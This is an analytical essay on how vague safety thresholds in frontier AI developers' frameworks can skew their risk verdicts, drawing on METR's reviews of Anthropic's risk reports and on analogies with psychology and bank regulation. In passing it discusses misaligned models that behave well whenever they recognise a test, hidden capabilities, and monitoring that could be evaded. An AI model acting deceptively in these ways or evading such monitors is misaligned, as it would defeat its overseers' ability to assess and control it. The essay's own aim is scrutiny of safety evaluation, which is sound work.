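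The most important change came in version 3.0, which removed the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, 2026, Anthropic had judged, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold. A model that could do all of a junior researcher's work would have crossed the old threshold, but it wouldn't cross the new one unless it also sped up progress enormously.

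Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk reduced the practical effect of this change. But the old text required the company to show how it had dealt with the risks from a model with misaligned goals. Version 3.0 instead recommends that developers make a similar argument, both for models that could carry out serious sabotage and at the higher research threshold. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation on sabotage but doesn't guarantee it.

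It is hard to tell whether version 3.1 raised or lowered the threshold. In 2024, Anthropic estimated average progress at 35-fold a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over two years, by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. Version 3.1's example of a doubling is an 81-fold gain, based on 9-fold yearly progress. That looks far easier to reach, but the example leaves out improvements after training. If they again contributed a factor of 3 a year, two years of progress would come to 729-fold (27 × 27).

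Anthropic's descriptions of version 3.1 also differ slightly. Its website says the update didn't significantly change the policy's substance, while the changelog says the new definition "involves some substantive changes" to reflect what the company had originally meant.

Version 3.4 made the criteria harder to meet. Besides adding the comparison with the fastest earlier rate, it required that the trend seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could lead" to this. Anthropic explained that it didn't want to count a case in which AI merely kept progress from slowing down. The new version took effect on July 8, and METR and Anthropic later disagreed about whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold as of about a week after that. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, but a company that redefines a disputed threshold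 so close to an assessment should expect people to ask what the result would have been under the old wording.

#### Small changes to the biology thresholds

In version 2.0, Anthropic's threshold for weapons covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. By version 3.0, a model had to help people "create/obtain and deploy" them to meet it. Under a strict reading, a model that only helps people make a weapon no longer meets the threshold.

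Version 2.0 also set a baseline, under which testers were to compare the model with the online resources of 2023, for people with funding and up to a year to work. Version 3.0 has no such comparison for existing weapons. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards throughout, so neither change has reduced protection so far. The changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 don't mention either change, and the entry for version 3.0 refers readers to a separate post.

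Version 3.3 changed several parts of the threshold for new weapons in May 2026. The damage now had to be only comparable to that of COVID-19 rather than "far beyond" it, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model now had to "functionally substitute" for rare experts rather than just "significantly help". A model that gave a team a lot of help without replacing a specialist could cross the old threshold but not the new one.

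Anthropic said only that the change would "better track the threat model of concern". In September, it concluded with some uncertainty that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. The earlier wording would have required Anthropic to assess how much the model helped as well as whether it could replace a specialist, so outsiders can't tell whether that wording would have led to the same conclusion.

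### OpenAI's two rewrites

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped rescoring a model's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards on and began asking whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Under the old criterion, a model could get a lower risk score simply by refusing the test questions. If OpenAI had still used it for Astra, the model might have scored well below Critical with safeguards on, and OpenAI could have treated the problem as solved. The 2025 text improved on this by making OpenAI assess the safeguards separately, but it didn't provide a better measure. Outsiders could compare a score with the old limit, and the word "sufficiently" gives them no limit to use.

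The rewrite changed the wording for biological weapons from "meaningfully improved assistance" to "meaningful counterfactual assistance", but testers must still decide what is meaningful.

OpenAI announced the next rewrite on August 18, 2026, when it already had evidence that Astra might be Critical. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The break-in at Hugging Face was the other reason. Judged by timing alone, this is the most suspect revision, because OpenAI announced it while its most dangerous model was under assessment.

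But OpenAI applied the 2025 thresholds and declared Astra Critical two weeks later, rather than using the rewrite to give the model a better rating. It also required its new monitoring whenever it used reinforcement learning on a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, it set out further procedures, including safety reviews before staff use a model and before its release.

The safeguard requirements are a greater concern than the thresholds, because OpenAI did not set out what safeguards a Critical model needed until it already knew which ones Astra had. Readers can judge the thresholds in any new framework by applying them to Astra. If a model with the same abilities would no longer count as Critical, OpenAI should explain why the old rating was wrong.

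### A stricter revision at Google DeepMind

Developers sometimes revise a framework to catch more risks. In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added levels meant to detect less extreme risks earlier. A model below every threshold in the previous version could reach one of the new levels. The addition can therefore make a verdict stricter but not more lenient, so the timing of the change matters much less. How much protection the new levels add depends on what Google DeepMind does when a model reaches one.

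A developer can also become more lenient without revising its criteria, and so without any changelog entry, if its baseline rises with other companies' models. Google DeepMind's baseline could rise this way under its 2025 framework.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies' safety practices twice a year, partly to put pressure on those that do badly. The July 2026 edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. An independent panel of technical and governance experts graded the nine companies from A to F in six areas, and the institute converts these grades to a scale from 4 to 0.

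Axios summed up the results in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The industry was weakest on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival, although the reviewers credited companies for work such as monitoring models' written reasoning and planning for a loss of control.

The seven-member panel used 37 indicators. According to Axios, it relied mostly on companies' policies and disclosures, research and press reports, along with a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond. The index is therefore better evidence about what companies have published than about what they do internally.

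Reviewers who compare two versions of a safety policy can easily see that a company has deleted a promise to pause, but not whether another company has kept the same promise with no intention of honoring it. If they took points off only for the deletion, they would reward the less honest company. If they ignored deletions, companies could drop any promise without hurting their reputations. A fair grade would have to take into account both the lost promise and the reason for dropping it, and experts could reasonably disagree about how much weight to give each.

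## Whether loose criteria lead to favorable verdicts

A developer can write a vague safety criterion and still apply it strictly, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra Critical after successful attacks on two hardened targets. For loose criteria to make verdicts too favorable, four things have to be true:

1. The criteria allow several defensible readings.
2. Those readings give different verdicts on the same model.
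3. The developer chooses among them when it already knows the test results and gains from a pass.
4. Nobody outside the company corrects the choice.

Loose wording alone makes some verdicts too favorable and others too harsh (variance). For verdicts to err consistently in one direction (bias), the developer must prefer one reading of the criteria and be free to choose it.

### The best of five readings

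Suppose a model should fail a criterion that has five defensible readings, each with an independent 20% chance of passing it. A developer that commits to one reading before testing has a 20% chance of wrongly passing the model. If the developer instead tries all five and keeps the most favorable, the model fails only if every reading fails it, so the chance of a wrong pass rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

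Keeping the most favorable reading also almost eliminates wrongful failures. If a model that should pass has an 80% chance of passing under each reading, a developer that commits to one reading will wrongly fail it 20% of the time, while one that picks the best of five will do so 0.03% of the time. But a pass becomes weaker evidence that the model should have passed. If half of all borderline models should fail, 20% of passes are wrong when the developer commits to one reading, and 40% when it picks the best of five.

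The 67% figure is probably too high for most real criteria, because real readings overlap. Two reviewers who disagree slightly about a cut-off still look at the same score, and a misleading score will mislead them both. A simple way to allow for this is to assume all five readings give the same verdict in some share of cases and are independent in the rest.

| How often all five readings agree automatically | Chance that the best of five wrongly passes the model |
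|---|---|
| Never | 67% |
| Half the time | 44% |
| 80% of the time | 29% |
| Always | 20% |

Listing five readings of a threshold shows little if four are small variations on the fifth. The choice of reading matters more when the readings rely on different evidence, such as a laboratory trial, a benchmark and a staff survey.

A developer can reach a favorable verdict without deliberately trying every reading of its criteria. If its staff look for faults in a test only when the score is alarming, they can get a similarly favorable result while sincerely believing they are being thorough.

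### One set of data, two sides of a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled, and METR's recent work shows how much the answer can vary. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

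Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The choice of baseline matters here too. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and 1.9 is about 1.6 times that. An analyst using METR's figures could therefore say either that progress had nearly doubled or that AI had made it about 60% faster.

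METR didn't apply Anthropic's exact threshold, which also requires a comparison with the fastest earlier rate of progress, so its range can't show whether a model crossed that threshold. But the range does show that even an organization with no product to sell can get results both above and below two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

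*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

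Anthropic's public sentence was a defensible summary, because the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader could easily take "not yet" to mean the company was well below two. Someone who had read only the private version could reasonably have written "about two, and possibly more".

#### Models far from any threshold

How a developer reads a loose criterion hardly matters for the many models that are far from the threshold. If a model that should fail has a 0.1% chance of passing under each of five independent readings, it will pass under at least one of them only about 0.5% of the time.

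This objection means that loose wording could affect far fewer verdicts, but the remaining ones are mostly about the most capable models. It also doesn't apply to a developer whose models stay near a threshold for several generations, as Anthropic's did in biology.

The interpretation of an unclear threshold can matter less when a developer applies stricter safeguards as a precaution. Once Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were necessary, different readings of the lower biology threshold no longer mattered much. Different readings can also lead to the same practical conclusion. METR doubted Anthropic's verdict on the early warning threshold but agreed that the risk was low.

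### Why a developer might want a pass, or a fail

Developers already know the test results when they interpret the criteria, since their own staff run most of the tests. They also benefit when a model passes, because they can release it sooner or avoid expensive safeguards. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities suggests that staff notice this incentive.

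Developers can have motives other than money for judging their own systems favorably. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a company can build AI responsibly, and Amodei says this influences the industry far more if the company is at the frontier. Someone who believes this has an unselfish reason to interpret doubtful evidence in favor of continuing, because stopping would seem to make the world less safe.

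#### Liability and reputation

Developers can also benefit from caution, because wrongly declaring a model safe could lead to lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which gives it another reason to avoid misleading statements about risk but also makes good news more valuable to the company.

Amodei lists steps Anthropic took in the past year that he says were good for safety and commercially costly, including strict biology filters, a delay to Mythos and support for California's AI law. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps came at substantial cost but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. The list is good evidence that the company doesn't always choose the most profitable option. It is weaker evidence about how staff read a borderline test result, because a company that makes large public sacrifices can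 still resolve small technical doubts in its own favor.

Liability works best for harms that are fairly common and easy to trace, such as a chatbot giving someone dangerous medical advice, and less well for catastrophes. If an AI-assisted attack caused $5 trillion in damage and the developer was worth $1 trillion, its owners could lose at most a fifth of the total, and they would pay only if a court established that the model had contributed. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore do too little to prevent the worst outcomes, even if the courts work well.

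#### Danger as publicity

A developer may even want to declare its model dangerous, since telling the world that the model can break into hardened systems also tells customers that it is very capable. Amodei himself points out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each step on his list.

Developers have different incentives when they judge a model's capabilities than when they judge its safeguards or misalignment. A developer motivated mainly by publicity would exaggerate how dangerous its model is, which would make its capability verdicts too strict. Publicity and caution may therefore partly offset the desire for a pass on capabilities. But a developer has little publicity to gain from reporting that its safeguards don't work or that its model has aims of its own.

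The ASL-3 and Astra decisions fit this pattern because in both cases the company treated the model as potentially dangerous and then judged its own safeguards good enough for release. They also fit the simpler explanation that the models were dangerous and the safeguards were good. Anthropic's August report is harder to explain as publicity. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but acknowledged that the evidence could plausibly support "very low". According to Mowshowitz, it also disclosed that AI agents had run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

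### What METR found in October 2026

Outsiders sometimes check developers' verdicts. METR, for example, has reviewed the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports since the 2025 pilot. It is less clear whether these reviews can correct a verdict that is too favorable.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the argument behind the August rating of "low". The section covers catastrophes that misaligned models could cause. Anthropic made eight main claims, including that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that serious hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

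METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which are supposed to keep a capable model from doing harm.

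They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If the next model were more dangerous, Anthropic could use the same methods and again report low risk.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would therefore have judged one of the main safeguards too favorably. This doesn't establish that Anthropic withheld the examples to make itself look better, since details of monitoring failures could help someone evade the monitoring.

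#### How four weak reasons become "very unlikely"

Anthropic's claim about hidden misalignment shows why the strength of such an argument is hard to judge. The company gave four lines of evidence that serious, general misalignment was absent. It thought that experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each made such misalignment "unlikely", that experiments with deliberately bad training made it "somewhat unlikely", and that the actual training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have caused it. From these it concluded that the misalignment was "very unlikely".

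Whether this conclusion follows depends on how much the four lines of evidence overlap. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 25% chance that the model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 3, and each line of evidence would cut those odds to a third on its own. If the four are independent, together they cut the odds to 1 to 243, or about 0.4%. But if all four have the same weakness, for instance because a misaligned model would behave well whenever it recognized a test, the last three add nothing and the odds fall only to 1 to 9, or 10%.

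Most people would call a 0.4% chance of a serious hidden flaw very unlikely, but many wouldn't say that of a 10% chance. The evidence probably overlaps partly, so the right figure in this example would be between the two. Two reviewers could accept every finding and still disagree about the conclusion if they assumed different amounts of overlap.

### Right verdicts on weak grounds

Agreement with a developer's safety verdict doesn't mean that the developer's evidence was good, because a verdict can be right even if the test behind it would have missed a problem. A smoke alarm with a dead battery, for example, is silent in a house that isn't on fire, but it would also be silent during a fire.

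METR (2026) had already found a clear example in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. The section concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarized the results.

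METR also thought the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could contribute to a catastrophe by greatly speeding up research before it could do all of the research itself. Evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully replace researchers therefore didn't rule out the danger.

METR accepted the verdict because of other evidence. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so since its release. Anthropic couldn't have used that lack of reports when it decided to release the model. An updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still concluded that the report didn't adequately support its verdict.

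The value of a survey like this depends on how often it would give a reassuring result for a dangerous model. Suppose it gives a reassuring result 95% of the time when a model is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't. A reviewer who initially saw a 10% chance that the model was dangerous would still see a chance of about 6.6% after a reassuring result. If the survey gave reassuring results for dangerous models only 5% of the time, that chance would fall to about 0.6%. Readers can't tell which kind of survey was used from a report that says only that the results were reassuring.

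Weak grounds for one verdict matter most when the developer reaches the next. If the risk was low because the models couldn't do much, that will stop being true as they improve, and the developer will need good evidence about safeguards and misalignment. It may not notice that it lacks this evidence, because the same methods have always turned out to give the right answer.

#### The limits of these outside checks

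Not all of METR's reviews criticize the developer. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 mostly represented the evidence clearly, although METR wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic had invited the review, which a company trying to hide weak arguments would have good reason to avoid.

Most of the checks come too late to affect the decision, though. METR published its October review more than three months after the date that the August report covers, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. Reviewers also depend heavily on evidence that the developer selects. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran only a few evaluations of its own, over ten business days. Anthropic could also edit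 the summary before METR approved the final text.

Finally, the public often can't check outside evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of AI research, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice if an evaluator is too friendly to a developer. She also thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. Outsiders can still call a claim they can't disprove poorly supported, as METR did, but that doesn't overturn the developer's verdict.

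Some ratings are too favorable because the developer lacks information, not because the criteria are loose. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic revised an earlier rating for existing chemical and biological weapons after it found an eleven-month gap in its filters. A more exact criterion wouldn't have prevented the error, because Anthropic didn't know about the gap when it made the earlier rating.

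### Which way the doubtful decisions went

If developers are biased rather than just inconsistent, we would expect them to resolve most doubtful points in their own favor. The table lists six doubtful points from 2026.

| Doubtful point | How the developer resolved it | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey | Counted it as a "no" | Favorable |
| A research speedup estimated at just under two | Reported "not yet" a factor of two | Favorable |
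| Whether Mythos 5.1 could help create new weapons | Judged it below the threshold, with some uncertainty | Favorable |
| Misalignment risk that could be "very low" or "low" | Chose "low" | Strict |
| Questions that Astra refused in biology tests | Counted them as correct answers | Strict |
| Whether two hardened targets were enough to rate Astra Critical | Decided that they were | Strict |

The even split is weak evidence that developers are neutral, because these cases aren't a random sample. Outside reviewers mostly look for places where a company understated the risk, so they will find more of those. Companies readily publicize their strict decisions, so those are easy to find too. The public may never hear about a doubtful point that a developer quietly resolved in its own favor.

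The burden that a strict decision places on the developer may be more informative than the number of decisions that went each way. The two strict decisions about Astra led to safeguards that OpenAI was able to build. The favorable decisions concerned higher thresholds or automated research, where Anthropic's policy calls for much more, including possible delays. This pattern would be expected if developers were more lenient when a strict decision would be harder to act on. But higher thresholds are also harder to reach, so an unbiased developer would more often find its models below them. Six cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

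### Flexible analysis in psychology

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with much better data. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how easily researchers can find an effect that doesn't exist if they make some of their decisions after seeing the results. In one experiment, 20 undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental song. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, the researchers found that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (P = 0.040). A song can't make anyone younger, so the result was false, even though the experiment used real participants and legitimate statistical methods.

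To measure the problem, Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect. They allowed themselves some common choices and counted how often at least one analysis gave a significant result. Psychologists conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive, which is a finding that an effect exists when it doesn't.

| What the researcher can choose | False positives |
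|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 more people per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to report | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each choice seems harmless on its own, but together they produce far more error. Four independent chances of error would have given a total of about 36%, but the actual figure was higher because every combination of choices is another possible analysis. A developer likewise chooses the test, the elicitation, the baseline and the cut-off, and a little freedom at each stage could add up to a lot.

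Without assuming dishonesty, the researchers blamed the combination of ambiguity about the right decision and the desire for a significant result. They cited a large literature on how people interpret ambiguous information in their own favor. Their own advice was also interpreted this way. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) open a retrospective on the paper by quoting a 2012 article that cited it to defend a small sample, arguing that an unnecessarily large one could have produced a false positive. But a sample size chosen in advance doesn't affect the false-positive rate.

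The parallel with AI fails in some important ways. The 60.7% applies to a researcher who tries everything and reports whatever works, so it shows what can happen rather than how often it does. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles cited the paper behind that figure to suggest that false positives were common in psychology. The 67% in the example of five readings also shows only what can happen.

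Psychologists usually want to find an effect, whereas a developer that wants its model to pass a safety test usually hopes to find none. The developer doesn't need to try many analyses to get that result, because a small trial or weak elicitation can miss a danger. That could make favorable errors easier to produce in AI than in psychology. However, a developer's decisions about its leading model attract far more scrutiny than an ordinary psychology experiment, and nobody has to declare a model safe just because one test found no danger.

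### Banks that rated their own loans

Banks' incentives more closely match those of AI developers. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. With a lower estimate, a bank needed less capital and could lend more.

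Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the effects with detailed data on German loans. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the older, standardized rules. The researchers could also compare the banks' predictions with later defaults.

The banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than the others, even though the banks' models had assigned them lower risk for regulatory purposes. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had officially estimated. In the version published in 2022, the researchers reported that banks with more to gain underreported risk more.

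This last result is especially useful for distinguishing bias from random error. If the banks had just been bad at forecasting, their errors should have gone in both directions, with no obvious reason to grow with the reward. Regulators had to approve the banks' models, so outside approval didn't prevent the problem.

A bank's interest rates revealed what it privately believed. Anthropic's August report is a rough parallel in AI, since its private version showed more doubt about the research speedup than its public version did. The difference at Anthropic was much milder, because the company's central estimate of the speedup was below two in both versions and it let METR describe the discrepancy.

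The comparison with banks has limits. A bank's risk estimate feeds into a formula, so even a slightly lower figure saves it money, while a developer usually gains only if a lower estimate moves its model below a threshold. Banks also make thousands of loans and find out within a few years which borrowers defaulted. Developers have no such record for catastrophes, so nobody can calculate how far off their estimates are. This makes bias harder to prove and honest mistakes harder for a developer to notice and correct.

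### A study that would settle the matter

Researchers could test for bias in AI safety verdicts by having independent experts grade the evidence again. They would collect several developers' past verdicts on models near a threshold, along with the evidence each developer had at the time. They would then remove the names of the company and model, the developer's conclusion, and any mention of later events.

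Before anyone saw the evidence, a separate group would write an exact version of each criterion, including the baseline, the cut-off and the burden of proof. Half the graders would apply these versions and the other half the developers' original wording. If graders using the original wording disagreed with one another much more often, loose wording would be causing variance. If developers were also consistently more lenient than those graders, that would point to bias.

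Suppose the developer's verdict differed from the graders' majority in 20 cases. If the developer were unbiased, it should be more lenient than the graders in about ten of them, and in 15 or more only about 2% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the graders are neutral. Experts who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried about AI or unusually friendly to the companies, and either would distort the result.

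The bank study suggests a way to distinguish developer bias from overly strict grading. The researchers could compare verdicts where a fail would have had serious consequences for the developer with verdicts where it would have changed little, for instance because the safeguards were already in place. Graders who were too strict in general would disagree with the developer in both groups. If developers were biased, the disagreement should be greater where they had more at stake. High-stakes thresholds may also be harder to judge, so the researchers would need to match the cases by how much the graders disagreed among themselves.

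Blinding would be imperfect, because many experts would recognize Astra from a description of its attacks. The researchers could ask graders to guess the company and check whether the guesses affected their verdicts. The graders would also need the raw transcripts and unpublished evidence, since otherwise they would see only what the developer had selected. Even then, regrading couldn't show what a model might have done under better elicitation, so the researchers would have to rerun some of the tests.

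The largest obstacle to studying this may be the small number of cases. Each developer has made only a few close decisions so far, so a large enough study would need several competing companies to hand over evidence they currently keep from one another.

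## What shared definitions would fix

Researchers who regraded old verdicts would need exact versions of the developers' criteria. Developers could also write these versions before testing a model and agree on them with their rivals. Each criterion would then be a specification, a definition exact enough that two independent testers would run the same test and reach the same verdict.

### The nine parts of a specification

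A specification for a dangerous capability has to state who is using the model, what they are trying to do and what help they would have without the model. It also has to state how hard testers try to bring out the capability, how many attempts they allow, who grades the results, what result crosses the threshold and what happens if the result is unclear. Finally, it has to set a date after which nobody can change these eight choices. Without that date, a developer could define all eight precisely, but only after seeing the scores.

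The biology criterion that most large developers use is loosely defined. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, found that the members' thresholds were slight variations on one idea. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy" biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what "significant" means, and that the right baseline is an open question.

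The table rewrites this criterion as a specification. It is only an illustration, and no developer uses these figures.

| Part | Forum's wording | Illustrative specification |
|---|---|---|
| Person using the model | Limited scientific expertise | Adults with a science or engineering degree outside biology and no laboratory experience since school |
| Task | Obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat | All three harmless core tasks from the trial by Hong and colleagues, within 39 four-hour sessions |
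| Baseline | Other available resources | Web search with AI answers blocked, plus one named open model saved in December 2023 |
| Elicitation | Not specified | Safeguards off, 20 business days for specialists to prepare prompts and tools, and a day of training for participants |
| Attempts | Not specified | 460 people in each group, who can repeat failed steps until the sessions run out |
| Grader | Not specified | Two outside biologists who don't know which group a sample came from, and a third if they disagree |
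| Cut-off | "Significantly" | People with the model succeed at least twice as often as people with the baseline |
| Unclear results | Developers weigh all the evidence | The model counts as over the threshold unless the whole 95% interval for the ratio is below 2 |
| Date fixed | Not specified | Before the model's training ends, with no changes until the verdict |

The saved model makes the baseline easier to reproduce because testers can run the same copy of an open model years later, whereas they can't restore the web as it was in 2021.

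Writing the specification also shows how many people the trial would need. If a share *p* of people succeed without the new model, and the model really makes no difference, each group needs roughly 2 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × (2.8 ÷ ln 2)² people for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. In the actual trial, 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, which gives about 460 people per group, or six times as many as took part. If the tasks were easy enough for 30% to succeed, the actual group size of about 76 would be enough. A developer could therefore choose between a very large trial and tasks that resemble weapon-making less closely. Under the phrase "significantly enables", a developer doesn't have to make that choice or disclose it.

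### Disputes that would end and disputes that would remain

Under this specification, testers couldn't change the verdict by recruiting biology graduates instead of engineers or by comparing the model with last year's chatbots. They would also know who had the burden of proof. Since the trial's interval for the core tasks included 2, the rule for unclear results would put the models over the threshold. A reviewer who wanted proof of danger could call the rule too strict but would have to agree that it puts the models over the threshold.

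Reviewers could still disagree about whether a doubling is the right cut-off. A rise from 6.6% to 13.2% might be tolerable if five people a year tried to make a weapon, but not if 5,000 did. The specification doesn't include an estimate of that number, so it defines a level of ability but not a level of risk.

They could also argue that the test measures the wrong thing. Someone who can produce a harmless virus in a supplied laboratory may be unable to obtain a dangerous one or spread it. The Forum similarly warns that information alone may not get a person past practical obstacles, such as finding a laboratory and materials. Even a perfectly reproducible verdict would then be weak evidence about the danger. The specification also would not show whether a model had hidden its ability, or settle what safeguards the developer should add.

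These disputes are worth having, and a specification lets people have them before the test, when nobody yet knows which cut-off will help which company's model.

### Agreeing on the questions or on the answers

Developers could agree to answer the same nine questions without agreeing on the answers. If one company used a 2021 baseline and another a 2023 baseline, outsiders could check each verdict against that company's own specification. But they couldn't tell from two verdicts of "below the threshold" which model was more dangerous. To make that comparison possible, the companies would also have to agree on the answers, which is much harder.

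Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, proposes something close to the easier option. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, would keep a public list of the points where developers make value judgments, and developers would explain their decision at each one. Her examples include OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct answers in its biology tests. This is a choice between overrating a model's ability and missing a danger, even though it looks like a technical detail. She thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed standards when the technology changes so fast.

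Her list would make it easier to challenge a choice. It would do less to stop a developer from choosing after seeing the results, unless the developer also had to submit its answers before testing.

Reporting standards have the same limitation. STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists details for developers to disclose, such as how they elicited the model's ability and what baseline they used, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Dhar and colleagues based their template for reporting AI tests on a review of 68 papers about gaps in reporting. They also want developers to publish a procedure for challenging a reported result, with criteria and deadlines for the response. A reader could use that procedure to contest a missing prompt or metric, but not to establish that a score of 80.6 is too low.

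### What existing standards and laws settle

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, comes closer to shared definitions for everyday harms. Its AILuminate benchmark tests chatbots on common sets of prompts in twelve categories of hazard, scores them with the same automated graders and uses the same cut-offs to assign one of five grades. These grades are therefore easier to compare than the harmless response rates that developers measure themselves. But the benchmark tests answers to prompts, so it can't show whether a model could guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

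General management standards settle much less. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework was influenced by ISO 42001 and by the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both concern how an organization manages AI risks, and a company could follow them without deciding how much uplift is too much. European standards bodies have focused on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

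The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed shared document on catastrophic risks. It sets out how developers can meet the safety and security duties in the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) legally defines catastrophic risk. The table shows how the Code and SB 53 handle the nine parts of a biology specification.

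| Part | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Person using the model | The developer decides | Not specified |
| Task | The developer writes scenarios for four listed risks, including weapons | Expert-level help to create or release a weapon |
| Baseline | Not specified | Partly: excludes information that is publicly available from sources other than AI models |
| Elicitation | State of the art, and at least equal to what relevant attackers could do | Not specified |
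| Attempts | Suggests repeated runs, without a number | Not specified |
| Grader | Qualified teams, usually including independent outsiders | The developer describes how it uses third parties |
| Cut-off | Measurable tiers that the developer chooses | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but no probability |
| Unclear results | An "appropriate" safety margin | Not specified |
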